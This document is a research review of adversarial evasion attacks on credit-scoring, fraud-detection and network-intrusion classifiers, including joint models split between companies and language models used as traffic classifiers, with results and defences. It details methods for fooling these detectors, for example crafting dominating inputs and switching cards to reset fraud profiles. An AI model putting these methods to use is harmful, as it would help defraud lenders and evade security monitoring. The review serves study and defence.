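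In their experiments, Pang and colleagues use a more practical test. An input dominates at the 95 per cent level if the joint model gives the attacker's chosen label for at least 95 per cent of the other party's test records when each is paired with that input. Among those records, the score may vary. In the example, where a score above 50 per cent means approval, the company needs *a* to be about 3.5 to dominate at the 95 per cent level and 4.5 at the 99 per cent level. If its features can't raise *a* above 2, it can get at most 75 per cent of applicants approved.

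An ordinary adversarial example is fitted to one value of the hidden feature. To get an applicant with b = −1 approved, the company could set a to 1.1. If it also set a to 1.1 for other applicants, only 53 per cent would be approved, because many have a lower b.

The 95 per cent figure somewhat overstates how much a dominating input helps the attacker, because the applicants still rejected are those with the worst bank records, whom the bank would have rejected anyway. With a at 0, the model in the example rejects 75 per cent of applicants, and a dominating input at the 95 per cent level gets 93 per cent of those rejected applicants approved. The share could be lower in practice, because the test pairs each input with other people's bank records, while applicants with poor records at the company probably tend to have poor records at the bank too.

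### Searching with a sample of 20

The attacker cannot try its input against all the bank's records, so it uses a small sample of records that resemble them. Pang and colleagues used 20 records. They suggest the company could get a few customers to submit known data to the bank and share that data with the company.

Starting from a normal input, the attacker takes each sample record in turn and looks for a small change to its own features that lowers

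α × (influence of the other party's features) + β × (loss for the chosen label).

The influence term measures how much small changes in the other party's features would affect the output. The loss is high when the joint model gives the chosen label a low probability. The attacker adds up the changes and repeats the process until the input dominates or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. With white-box knowledge, the attacker can calculate the best direction directly. Otherwise, it estimates the direction by comparing joint outputs for slightly different records.

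A sample of 20 can represent thousands of hidden records because the changes needed for different records are similar. Pang and colleagues split these changes into their main directions. Changes built from only five directions made the input dominate more than 80 per cent of the other party's records on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and nearly all of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

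They also tested a version that limits each feature's change to its variance in the attacker's normal data, to keep the altered values plausible. This limit is odd because variance is in squared units. Without rescaling, an income measured in thousands with a standard deviation of 20 could change by 400.

### Results on six datasets

The experiments used logistic regression and split neural networks, run on the software frameworks FedML and FATE. In the Credit dataset, which covers 30,000 cardholders, the attacker held 13 features and the other party held 10. In the Vehicle dataset, each party held nine. In the image datasets, each party held half of every picture. In NUS-WIDE, the attacker held image features and the other party held text. In VQA, the attacker supplied an image and the other party asked questions about it.

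The table gives the percentage of the attacker's test inputs that dominated at the 95 per cent level. For VQA, an image had to dominate all the questions about it. The attacker did not know the other party's model.

| Dataset | Unaltered | Limited changes, 20 real samples | Limited changes, 20 random samples | Unlimited changes, 20 real samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 25.0 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 99.0 |
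| Vehicle | 0.9 | 87.1 | 57.2 | 96.4 |
| NUS-WIDE | 0.0 | 40.0 | 14.9 | 45.2 |
| MNIST | 0.9 | 33.9 | 15.5 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6 | 91.3 | 69.3 | 97.7 |
| VQA | 0.8 | 10.9 | 21.4 | 41.5 |

For the random samples, the attacker knew only the range of each hidden feature and drew values uniformly from it. *VTarbel* (2025), which presents an attack on joint models with a detector, notes that some earlier attacks assume access to other parties' test samples. In Pang and colleagues' tests, doing without real samples usually lowered the success rate but never prevented the attack. Credit and Vehicle both used logistic regression, an additive model in which the best changes do not depend on the hidden features, so we would expect little difference on either. There was almost none on Credit, but on Vehicle the success rate fell by 30 percentage points.

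Credit is the dataset closest to the bank's problem, but its results are hard to interpret. A quarter of the unaltered inputs already dominated, and so did 52.7 per cent of inputs drawn at random from the attacker's feature space. Perhaps most cardholders get the same label anyway, which would make it easy to dominate in favour of that label. The limited attack reached 54.1 per cent, hardly better than random, while the white-box version reached 87.6 per cent.

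The comparison on MNIST is more informative. Ordinary adversarial examples, made with a standard one-step method, dominated in 0.2 per cent of cases, and random inputs never did. Pang and colleagues also tried universal perturbations, each a single change that makes a classifier mislabel many different images. These fooled the joint model about 90 per cent of the time. But when the attacker applied them to its own half of the images, none of its inputs dominated at the 95 per cent level, compared with 33.9 per cent for the limited attack. Universal perturbations are meant to alter the whole image and produce any wrong label, so this result is little evidence of how well they do that.

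Some altered half-images formed a readable digit with the other party's half, yet the joint model still gave the attacker's label. It had learned to add up evidence from the two halves but not to check whether they belonged together. It therefore missed the mismatches between controllable and unknown features that an ideal detector could use, as described in the worked model.

The researchers also searched for dominating inputs by fuzzing, a software-testing method that repeatedly mutates inputs and keeps the promising ones. They report finding 2,320 in 92 hours, of which 1,689 were at the 95 per cent level and 631 at stricter levels. The 92 hours match the combined length of 11 separate runs, each lasting two or 12 hours. The search requires the honest party to report how much influence its features have, so developers can use it to test their own system, but the total does not show what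 a lone attacker could find.

The attacker may have a financial motive as well as evasion. If the parties share payment according to influence, a dominating input also raises the attacker's share, which Pang and colleagues estimate would go from 46 to 86 per cent on the Credit dataset.

### The share of features held

To measure the effect of the attacker's share of the features, Pang and colleagues moved the line dividing each image between the two parties. The table gives the percentage of the attacker's unaltered inputs that dominated at the 95 per cent level.

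| Attacker's share of the image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 39% | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 57% | 5.8 | 13.9 |
| 64% | 50.4 | 31.3 |
| 68% | 72.4 | 36.2 |

On MNIST, the rate rose from 5.8 to 50.4 per cent when the attacker held 18 of the 28 columns of pixels instead of 16. This resembles the steep middle of the S-shaped curve for an additive detector, although these inputs were unaltered. An attacker who could alter the inputs succeeded nearly every time once it held more than about 64 per cent of an MNIST image or half of a CIFAR-10 image.

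How often a party's inputs dominate depends on more than the number of columns it holds. The other party's inputs, with 20 columns from the right of the image, dominated 94.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the attacker's, with 19 columns from the left. One extra column seems unlikely to account for all of that difference.

Pang and colleagues recommend dividing the features fairly evenly between the parties. This may not be practical for a bank and a lending company, which cannot choose what they know about their customers. A model's structure can also limit the attacker's influence. In a joint decision tree, each party holds some of the branching points and cannot affect records that never reach the points it holds.

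### More parties, and choosing which to corrupt

When there are more parties, each usually holds a smaller share of the features. Pang and colleagues repeated the white-box attack with two, three and five parties, one of them dishonest. The table gives the percentage of its inputs that the dishonest party could make dominate at the 95 per cent level.

| Parties | MNIST, limited changes | MNIST, unlimited | CIFAR-10, limited changes | CIFAR-10, unlimited |
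|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.5 | 92.9 | 98.9 | 99.6 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 56.0 | 51.2 | 83.7 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 48.0 | 49.3 | 64.4 |

Limited changes to MNIST became much less effective, but the attacker still succeeded about half the time on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the features. In another test, two of the parties used dominating inputs without coordinating. One of them controlled the label in 98.7 per cent of MNIST predictions with three parties and 93.5 per cent with five.

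An attacker who can corrupt several parties has to decide which ones. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies an outsider who intercepts the messages between the parties and the server. The attacker can alter the messages of a fixed number of parties, but knows neither the model nor the other parties' messages. An attacker who can corrupt two of seven parties has 21 possible pairs to choose from, while one who can corrupt three of 28 has 3,276 possible sets.

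Yao and colleagues treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Here the machines are sets of parties, and the payout is the attack's success rate on a batch of records. The attacker chooses among the sets with an existing method called Thompson sampling. In each round, the attacker draws a random number for every set from a normal distribution centred on that set's average success so far, then corrupts the set with the highest number. The distribution is wide for sets the attacker has seldom tried, so they are still sometimes chosen. Yao and colleagues speed up the method by leaving out any set whose best results so far fall short of the leading set's average.

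Across six datasets, the attack succeeded in 38 to 99 per cent of attempts to obtain a chosen label, and in 41 to 99 per cent of attempts to change a given label. Success rose with the number of corrupted parties, but Yao and colleagues plot the rates without stating them. Corrupting the best set of parties worked much better than corrupting other sets of the same size. On a dataset of clothing images split into seven strips, the search settled on parties 1 and 7, which would hold the outer edges if the strips are numbered from left to right.

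This attacker fits a change to each record instead of looking for dominating inputs. To compensate for the hidden features, it queries the server up to 2,000 times about each record and sees how the probabilities change. On Credit, the search began with 50 rounds of 32 records, which could take up to 3.2 million queries. The system allows repeated queries in case messages get lost, but a bank would probably notice 2,000 requests about one applicant.

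### Defences for joint models

Pang and colleagues tested adversarial training, which trains the model on ordinary adversarial examples, and found that it did little against dominating inputs. The success rate of the white-box attack with limited changes fell only from 34.5 to 33.4 per cent on MNIST, and it rose from 87.6 to 96.0 per cent on Credit.

Retraining on the dominating inputs worked better. It stopped 64.2 per cent of the known dominating inputs on MNIST and 94.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The researchers did not report a new attack on the retrained models, and they doubt that retraining could prevent all future attacks. Retraining gives the honest party's features more influence, so that party would be in a stronger position to attack if it later turned dishonest.

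They also tried to detect dominating inputs by grouping the intermediate results that the attacker's part of the model sends to the coordinator. With equal numbers of normal and dominating inputs, this was 72 per cent accurate on Credit and 60 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The defender needs those intermediate results and labelled examples of both kinds of input.

Yao and colleagues tested three defences against their own attack. Adding random noise to the messages and taking a majority vote over 100 trials made little difference to attempts to change a given label, and neither did randomly switching off parts of the server's network during training. The most effective defence cleaned the messages with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct normal messages, before the server used them. It lowered the success rate of those attempts by 35 to 72 per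 cent, but some still succeeded.

*Robust Federated Inference* (2025) describes a related method from 2022 that also uses an autoencoder to recover the parties' original responses. The paper warns that cleaning alone is vulnerable to stronger attacks. Methods that compare many parties' responses would be of limited use to a bank with one partner, because a disagreement between two parties does not show which is dishonest.

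The bank could instead check its partner's work. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) describes a defence in which the party requesting predictions checks as many of the other party's results as it can without delaying the service. If it finds tampering, it can stop the joint predictions and reclaim its costs. If it checked a random 5 per cent of predictions and always recognised tampering, an attacker who altered 50 records would have an 8 per cent chance of escaping detection. But if the check covers only the calculation, a partner that ran its part of the model correctly on false customer data would still pass.

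## Credit and fraud records: changing one field moves others

The dishonest company in the joint scoring experiments could enter any values for its own features. A loan applicant has less freedom because the fields of an application depend on one another. Suppose a lender offers loans over 36 or 60 months. An applicant who switches from 36 to 60 lowers the monthly instalment, which also lowers the ratio of instalment to income. They cannot choose 48 months or change their credit history.

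Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *TabularBench* (2024), point out that lenders also compute some features internally, in ways the applicant does not know. The applicant therefore cannot predict how these features will change, though they always agree with the rest of the record. Two fields that the applicant fills in can contradict each other, which reveals the attack if the lender checks for contradictions.

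### Updating linked features during the search

An attacker could ignore these links while searching for an evasive record and correct the contradictions afterwards. Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, found that this almost never worked against a neural network that detected malicious web domains using 89 features computed from a company's web logs. They judged that an attacker could change 31 of these features, including the number of connections to the domain and the average number per computer.

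Their own method, FENCE, keeps the record consistent throughout the search. It repeats these steps until the network changes its label or the search reaches a limit:

1. Find the controllable feature with the strongest effect on the score.
2. If other features depend on it, change the main feature of the group, such as the total number of connections, and recompute the rest.
3. If the record is now too far from the original, halve the change and try again.

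An ordinary attack raised the number of connections to one domain from 15 to 233.56 and the average per computer to 59.94. Only one computer had contacted the domain, so the two numbers should have been equal. In another example, FENCE multiplied the bytes sent and received by the same factor, which left their ratio at 16.15. But it also raised the domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have had to register the domain about nine years earlier. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge that waiting is a drawback and say that FENCE could hold this feature fixed.

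Chernikova and Oprea tested the attacks on 412 malicious domains that the network had labelled correctly. FENCE evaded the network with 98.3 per cent of them. The ordinary attack succeeded with 98 per cent, but the records it produced broke the rules. After they corrected the dependent features in those records, only 2 of the 412 still evaded the network. The paper gives this as "0.005%", but 2 divided by 412 is about 0.5 per cent.

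The ordinary attack minimises the change needed to alter the label, so a small correction can easily undo it. A version of FENCE with a similar aim still succeeded with 79 per cent of the domains. But it changed only about four features on average, while the ordinary attack changed almost all of them. Changing fewer features leaves fewer contradictions to correct, so the timing of the corrections may not explain the whole difference.

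### A gradient search followed by an evolutionary one

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), applied the same idea to credit records. They used 1.2 million loans from the online lender Lending Club, treated the 19 features under the lender's control as fixed, and wrote ten rules linking the fields.

The attack turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows as the record moves away from it. If the term must be 36 or 60 months and the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts, the penalty is

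min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts).

A 48-month loan to someone with 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 would have a penalty of 14, with 12 for the loan term and 2 for the excess open accounts. The attack searches for a record that increases the classifier's error while keeping the penalties low. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. It tries two starting points, the original record and a random one nearby.

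Penalties alone rarely make two numbers exactly equal, so after every step the attack recomputes any field defined by a formula. On the credit data, the attack reduced the accuracy of one network, TabNet, to 6.3 per cent with this recomputation and 30.4 per cent without it.

If the gradient search fails on a record, the attack switches to an evolutionary search. This keeps a population of altered versions of the record, combines and mutates them, and selects those that best fool the classifier, stay close to the original and satisfy the rules. Unlike the gradient search, it needs only the network's output scores, not its parameters.

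The table shows how often, in percent, each network correctly labelled bad loans, phishing addresses, traffic from infected computers and patients who died, before and after the attack. An attack counts as failed if the altered record breaks a rule.

| Network | Credit | Phishing | Botnet traffic | Hospital survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 → 7.9 | 93.6 → 8.9 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 75.5 → 45.9 |
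| RLN | 68.3 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.8 | 97.8 → 94.0 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| VIME | 67.0 → 2.4 | 92.5 → 49.5 | 95.1 → 40.8 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
| STG | 66.4 → 53.6 | 93.3 → 58.0 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 77.6 → 63.8 |
| TabNet | 67.4 → 0.4 | 93.4 → 11.0 | 96.1 → 0.0 | 79.7 → 5.3 |

On the credit data, four of the five networks ended with accuracy below 8 per cent. An earlier gradient attack, which also used penalties but had a fixed schedule of step sizes, did not lower any network's accuracy on these loans. The new gradient search alone reduced RLN's accuracy from 68.3 to 0.2 per cent under the same rules. The earlier attack therefore failed because it searched poorly, and its failure is little evidence of how well the rules protected the network.

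Lending Club had approved all of these loans, and the "bad" ones were those that borrowers did not repay. The attack therefore makes loans that borrowers will not repay look like good ones. The simulated attacker knows every field, including the formulas for the computed ones. A real applicant would know much less, so these results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of what applicants could do.

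Lenders often use decision trees rather than neural networks. XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the results of many trees, fell from 68.3 to 9.1 per cent under a direct attack on the credit data. It fell to 9.4 per cent when the attacker instead altered records to fool the best of the five neural networks, used as a surrogate for XGBoost.

### What training on altered records achieves

Simonetto and colleagues then trained the networks on altered records. On the credit data, this raised TabTransformer's accuracy under attack from 7.9 to 70.3 per cent and RLN's from 0 to 63.0 per cent, and both also improved slightly on unaltered bad loans. VIME reached only 10.4 per cent. The training made the other two networks far worse on unaltered bad loans, of which STG then recognised 15.6 per cent and TabNet none.

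Adding synthetic records from a generator called CT-GAN raised the share of bad loans that TabTransformer, VIME and STG recognised under attack to between 77 and 81 per cent. The original networks had recognised at most 70 per cent without any attack. Some of the improvement may come from rejecting more loans in general, because a model that rejected every applicant would score 100 per cent on this measure. Three networks scored 100 per cent under attack on the hospital data, which suggests they may have given nearly every patient the same label.

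*TabularBench* extended the comparison to more than 200 models. Networks with similar ordinary accuracy often differed widely in accuracy under attack. On the credit data, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack was 0.15 with standard training and 0.76 after training on altered records. No method of generating extra training data was best in every case, but the simplest, which mixes half the fields of one record with half the fields of another from the same class, was often the best.

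Simonetto and colleagues also found that attacks which ignore the rules make models look more robust than they are, probably because many of the altered records are invalid and count as failed attacks. A defender who relied on such a test could choose a poor model. They acknowledge that their benchmark has a similar weakness, because it applies the same attack to every model without adapting it to each defence.

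### Learning the rules from data

People wrote the rules for the credit data by hand. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) used database software to find rules automatically. Each rule lists facts that cannot all be true of a pair of records. For example, a rule might forbid two customers from having the same postcode but different cities. The software allows a few exceptions because real data contain errors.

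They tested the rules on records from a bank's marketing campaigns, some of which they altered to break relations known to hold. One such relation is that a client the bank had never contacted has no result from an earlier campaign. A set of 5,000 learned rules caught 75.1 per cent of the broken records and accepted 88.3 per cent of genuine ones. The method that Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues had used in 2021 produced 51,000 rules. These accepted 99.1 per cent of genuine records but caught only 7.9 per cent of the broken ones, so an altered record could easily satisfy them and still be impossible.

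CaFA measures the attacker's effort by how far each field moves and how many fields change. It limits each numerical field to a change of one thirtieth of its range, so an age field that runs from 20 to 80 can change by at most two years. It then repeats the attack many times, each time freezing the field that contributed least. Finally, a solver changes as few additional fields as possible to satisfy the learned rules. Successful attacks changed 15 to 30 per cent of the fields on average, or roughly two to four in records of 10 to 13 fields.

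The table shows the effect of enforcing the 2021 rules on a phishing detector. It gives the percentage of all test records that both satisfied the rules and received the wrong label.

| Attack | Rules ignored | Rules enforced |
|---|---|---|
| CaFA | 77.7 | 87.6 |
| Projected gradient descent, tuned by Ben-Tov and colleagues | 3.3 | 67.1 |
| The 2021 attack, as they reproduced it | 2.8 | 32.4 |

Enforcing the rules raises these percentages because the table counts invalid records as failures, and the attacks that ignored the rules produced many invalid records. Most of CaFA's records were already valid before the repair, probably because CaFA had changed so few fields.

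Repairing records afterwards worked much better here than it had for Chernikova and Oprea. The success rate of projected gradient descent, which ignored the rules during its search, rose from 3.3 to 67.1 per cent after the repair. The phishing records had only 10 fields, the solver could choose which ones to change, and the 2021 rules were probably easy to satisfy. An attacker can therefore sometimes ignore the rules while searching and repair the records afterwards.

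Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to edit 11 real phishing pages by hand to match the altered records. The best versions of the attack produced working pages that evaded the detector in six of the 11 cases. The 5,000-rule approach did no better than limiting the number of changed fields. The learned rules missed subtle relations, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of links on a page.

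### Card fraud and spending profiles

Fraud detectors for card payments rely heavily on features computed from a card's history, such as the number of payments in the last 24 hours or the total spent in the last hour. The fraudster controls these features only indirectly. If a card's total for the hour is 1,200, including a current payment of 100, reducing that payment to 50 lowers the total only to 1,150. To raise the number of recent payments from 5 to 12, the fraudster would have to move seven other payments into the same period.

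In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) simulated a fraudster who changes the original fields of a payment, then worked out how the profile features would change as a result. Six of the seven researchers worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. They used about 34 million online card payments from a private dataset, 1.2 per cent of them fraudulent, and about 250 features that experts had designed for a real system.

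Some updates can be calculated exactly, like the change in the hourly total. The effect of changing a payment's time is harder to calculate because different payments then fall within the 24 hours. For profiles that cover many payments, such as a large shop's monthly sales, the researchers looked up the average value at the new time. For smaller profiles, they trained a model to predict the new value. They discarded the profile features that these models predicted badly, after checking that the detector hardly needed them.

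They also gave each change a cost, based on interviews with fraud experts:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the internet address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details kept | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

Links between fields can help the fraudster. Switching to a new card number costs more than any change to the amount, but it resets the whole card profile, so the number of recent payments goes back to one. Changing cards was very effective in the tests. With 500 random attempts per payment, the success rate ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent, depending on how much the attacker could spend.

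To defend the detector, Melo and colleagues repeated the following cycle:

1. Attack a sample of the fraudulent payments in the training data, using the detector's scores to find the best changes within a cost limit.
2. Update the profile features of the altered payments.
3. Continue training the detector, which consists of decision trees, on the altered and unaltered payments.
4. Make new attacks on separate validation data and stop when the detector no longer improves.

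They attacked 5 per cent of the fraudulent training payments in each cycle, because larger shares reduced performance on unaltered payments. Their main measure averages the detection rate over thresholds with false-alarm rates of up to 1 per cent. Moderate attacks reduced this measure by about 30 per cent for the original detector, and the strongest reduced it to the level of random guessing. The retrained detectors avoided these large losses but performed 4 to 7 per cent worse on unaltered payments.

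Attacking the updated detector in each cycle makes this a better test than replaying old attacks. However, the tests used the same kinds of change as the training. Outsiders cannot check the results because Feedzai's data is private, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that its methods work. The simulation also updates the profile only for the altered payment and does not rescore later ones. A fraudster who makes ten payments leaves traces that could expose the last few, but the study does not measure this.

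### When rules reduce an attacker's success

A rule only removes records that an attacker could otherwise use, so it cannot help an attacker who has unlimited time to search. It may not hinder them either, if enough evasive records satisfy it. The botnet data in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, which had 360 rules, show how a limited search can make rules seem more protective than they are. The gradient search failed against all five networks. The table gives the percentage of malicious records that four of these networks still labelled correctly as the evolutionary search ran for longer.

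| Generations | RLN | VIME | STG | TabTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.8 | 76.0 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| 100 | 94.0 | 40.8 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| 200 | 24.1 | 6.0 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 95.3 | 95.1 |

RLN seemed almost immune after 100 generations, but by 1,000 the attack had evaded it with essentially every record. The rules had made evasive records harder to find without eliminating them.

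The number of rules also affected how well the attacks worked. Of the 360 rules, 324 required one statistic to be no larger than another, such as a minimum and a maximum. When Simonetto and colleagues dropped these, VIME's accuracy after 100 generations fell from 40.8 to 2.4 per cent. With a tenth of the 324 rules and none of the others, the gradient search reduced TabNet's accuracy to 43.0 per cent. Accuracy was 84.5 per cent with half of the 324 and 95.3 per cent with all of them. The evolutionary search evaded TabNet completely even with all 360 rules.

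The rules do not seem to explain why STG resisted the attack, since its accuracy stayed at 95.3 per cent even when the researchers enforced only the 34 rules on packet size. STG learns to ignore some features, so it may have relied on ones the attacker could not change. The attacker could change only 432 of the 756 features in these data, however long the search ran.

Rules between fields therefore protect a classifier mainly from attackers who ignore the rules or cannot search for long. A bank can limit the search by withholding exact scores and blocking repeated attempts, which would make even a few rules more useful. Fields that the attacker cannot edit protect the classifier for longer, if it relies on them and the attacker cannot replace them all at once, as a fraudster does by switching to a new card.

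## Network traffic classifiers in 2026: who sets which feature

In July 2026, Li sorted the features in five public datasets into three groups: those the attacker can control directly, those the attacker can control only indirectly, and those that depend on the remote machine, the network or the monitor.

Li's simulated attacker changed only the directly controllable features. The attacker trained a surrogate model with XGBoost, altered records to increase the surrogate's error, and tested the altered records on nine other classifiers. Seven were language models, which receive each record as a short text and output a label such as "Probe". The others were a neural network and LightGBM, which uses decision trees in a similar way to XGBoost. Li tested five limits on how much a feature could change, from 1 to 50 per cent of its range.

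The table gives the average success rate against the language models, as a share of the malicious records that each model had labelled correctly before the attack.

| Dataset | Controllable features | Share of features | Evasion success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 20 of 41 | 49% | 39% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 15 of 41 | 37% | 41% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 56% | 78% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 33% | 64% |
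| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 30% | 57% |

Li counts any wrong label as a success. If a model mistakes a denial-of-service attack for a probe, it still raises an alarm, so these rates probably overstate how often the attacks would go unnoticed.

### Why the number of features does not predict success

The attack had its highest success rate on the dataset with the fewest controllable features. Across the five datasets, the correlation between success rate and the number of controllable features is 0.01. The correlation with the share of features that are controllable is 0.26, which means little with only five datasets.

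Even a strong correlation would not isolate the effect of attacker control, because the datasets also contain different attacks and have between three and ten possible labels. The set of models differs too, because Li excluded those that performed poorly on unaltered records, which left four language models for UNSW-NB15 and seven for RT-IoT2022. The share of controllable features also depends partly on how the researcher prepares the data. For CIC-IDS-2018, Li kept 25 of the original 79 features after removing those that hardly varied or closely tracked another feature.

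An experiment that measures the effect of attacker control has to vary only which features the attacker can change, keeping the data and the classifier the same. Sheatsley and colleagues did this on NSL-KDD by freezing random features. Making the attacker forge more features does not guarantee safety. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026) raised the number from 15 to 54 by combining two sources of traffic evidence, but an attacker who forged all 54 still evaded the detector.

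Li's comparison of classifiers is more informative, because every classifier received the same altered records. The next table gives success rates in per cent for two of his methods, one that changes many features at once and one that picks a single feature at each step. These rates also cover harmless records that the attack made a classifier mislabel, so they differ from those above.

| Dataset | Language models, many features | Language models, one at a time | LightGBM, many features | LightGBM, one at a time | Neural network, many features |
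|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6 | 11.3 | 32.0 | 20.2 | 0.9 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3 | 2.7 | 32.7 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1 | 37.8 | 47.8 | 63.1 | 22.2 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8 | 2.7 | 44.1 | 18.9 | 3.9 |

On RT-IoT2022, changes to the same 27 features fooled the language models 54 per cent of the time and LightGBM 7.5 per cent. On HIKARI-2021, LightGBM was easier to fool than the language models. Li attributes the neural network's low evasion rates to poor transfer from a surrogate made of decision trees. He did not attack the network directly, so the low rates do not show that it is robust.

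### Changing many features or one at a time

Changes to many features transferred better to all the language models on every dataset. A method that picks one feature at a time selects the change that most increases the surrogate's error, and that change may only exploit a quirk of the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate is less likely to flag a connection that sends more than 1,000 bytes. The attacker raises the count from 980 to 1,020, but a target that has a threshold of 1,100, or ignores the byte count, will not change its label. If the attacker changes 20 features, the target is more likely to rely on some of them.

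LightGBM on CIC-IDS-2018, the one exception among the conventional classifiers, supports this explanation. It agreed with the surrogate on 98 per cent of records, and changing one feature at a time worked better. The language models agreed with the surrogate on only 25 to 68 per cent of records. Li treats agreement as a rough measure of similarity and does not claim that it causes the difference.

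The one-at-a-time method takes ten steps, each half the permitted limit, so its changes add up to at most five times the limit. The other method can change all 27 controllable features in RT-IoT2022 by the full limit, so part of its advantage may come from making larger changes overall.

The surrogate may also contribute less to the attack's success than it seems. Li compared surrogate-guided changes with random changes to the controllable features, using the model LLaMA3-8B and limiting each change to 15 per cent of the feature's range. On RT-IoT2022, guided changes succeeded 60.7 per cent of the time and random ones 45.2 per cent. On HIKARI-2021, the rates were 12.6 and 8.9 per cent. (The 12.6 per cent is hard to reconcile with Li's main result of 45.8 per cent for the same model and dataset.) When Li gave the model the records in another text format, random changes did at least as well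 as guided ones.

Li's follow-up, *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, applied random changes to traffic records, then rounded counts to whole numbers and recomputed related values. LLaMA3-8B gave the correct label the highest score for only 14.8 per cent of the RT-IoT2022 records and 32.1 per cent of the CIC-IDS-2018 records, compared with 92.3 per cent for HIKARI-2021. The model may have mislabelled some of these records before the changes. On at least some datasets, changing many values at once seems to cause many of the errors, even without a surrogate model to guide the changes.

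Two other results from Li fit this explanation. Three very different kinds of surrogate gave average success rates of 50.1, 49.6 and 50.5 per cent. How far the features could change also made little difference to the language models. On CIC-IDS-2018, success was 70.9 per cent when features could move by 1 per cent of their range and 75.6 per cent when they could move by half of it. Li suggests that even a small change to a number can alter several pieces of text a language model reads. He did not test this by giving a similar model the numbers directly.

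### Rounding, replay and the models tested

Li tested how rounding packet counts and similar values to whole numbers would affect the attack, but only on NSL-KDD. Rounding made no measurable difference at the smallest limit on how far features could move. It cut the success rate by 3.6 per cent when features could move by 5 per cent of their range, and by 22 to 26 per cent when they could move by 15 per cent or more. If these reductions are relative, the larger ones would lower a success rate of 40 per cent to about 30 per cent.

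Li did not replay the altered records as real traffic. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that an attack can lose most of its effect at that step. Their attack altered only the gaps between packets, and it clearly changed the detector's score while the data remained in memory. But when they saved the packets to a file and read them back, the score returned almost to its original value. The file format requires times in whole microseconds, and each packet has to come after the one before it. These constraints undid part of the adjustment. Their detector and attack were quite different from Li's, so the loss may not be the same size for Li's attack.

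Li's study tested small open language models, with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Some of the models were also poor classifiers even on unaltered records, where Li required a macro-F1 score of at least 0.45 out of 1. To calculate macro-F1, each label gets a score that combines the share of its records the model finds with how often the model is right when it uses that label. These scores are then averaged, with each label given the same weight.

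A defence that works for one kind of classifier may not work for another. Li rounded the controllable features to steps of 5 per cent of their range before classification, to remove small changes. On RT-IoT2022, the rounding cut the attack's success against LightGBM by 60 per cent, but against the language model Gemma2-9B by only 7 per cent. On HIKARI-2021, it raised the success rate against LLaMA3-8B from 39.6 to 45.2 per cent. Training LightGBM on altered records reduced the attack's success by at least 97 per cent on both datasets, but Li did not try this with the language models.

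### Changing 42 features on corrected data

An attacker who controls half the features may still have little success. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Abdulhamid Zaro attacked four detectors trained on a version of the CIC-IDS2017 dataset in which other researchers had fixed many errors in the labels and in how connections were recorded. Zaro removed duplicate records and set each detector's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

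The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, including the size and timing of the packets it sent and some statistics for the whole connection. Li would count some of these as indirectly controllable. The server's replies and the TCP flags stayed fixed. Zaro tried random changes, attacks through a surrogate, white-box attacks on the two neural detectors, and attacks that queried the detector's score. For the two detectors made of decision trees, another search used values just above and below the trees' thresholds.

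The table gives the lowest detection rate, in per cent, under any of these attacks. The attacker can roughly double a typical feature under the smaller limit and change it fivefold under the larger one. The last column gives the average detection rate for unaltered attacks of a kind that Zaro left out of the training data.

| Detector | Smaller changes | Larger changes | Unfamiliar kind of attack |
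|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7 | 99.3 | 76.2 |
| XGBoost | 99.7 | 99.2 | 40.2 |
| Convolutional network | 90.9 | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Transformer | 94.6 | 66.7 | 22.8 |

Zaro used an exact solver to look for any evasive record within the limits, so a weak search does not explain why the tree detectors held up so well. Even with the larger limit, the solver proved that no such record existed for at least 98.8 per cent of the sampled attacks on the random forest and 99.3 per cent of those on XGBoost. Zaro suspects that the trees rely heavily on the server's replies and the TCP flags, but did not check. Letting the attacker change those features as well would be a simple test.

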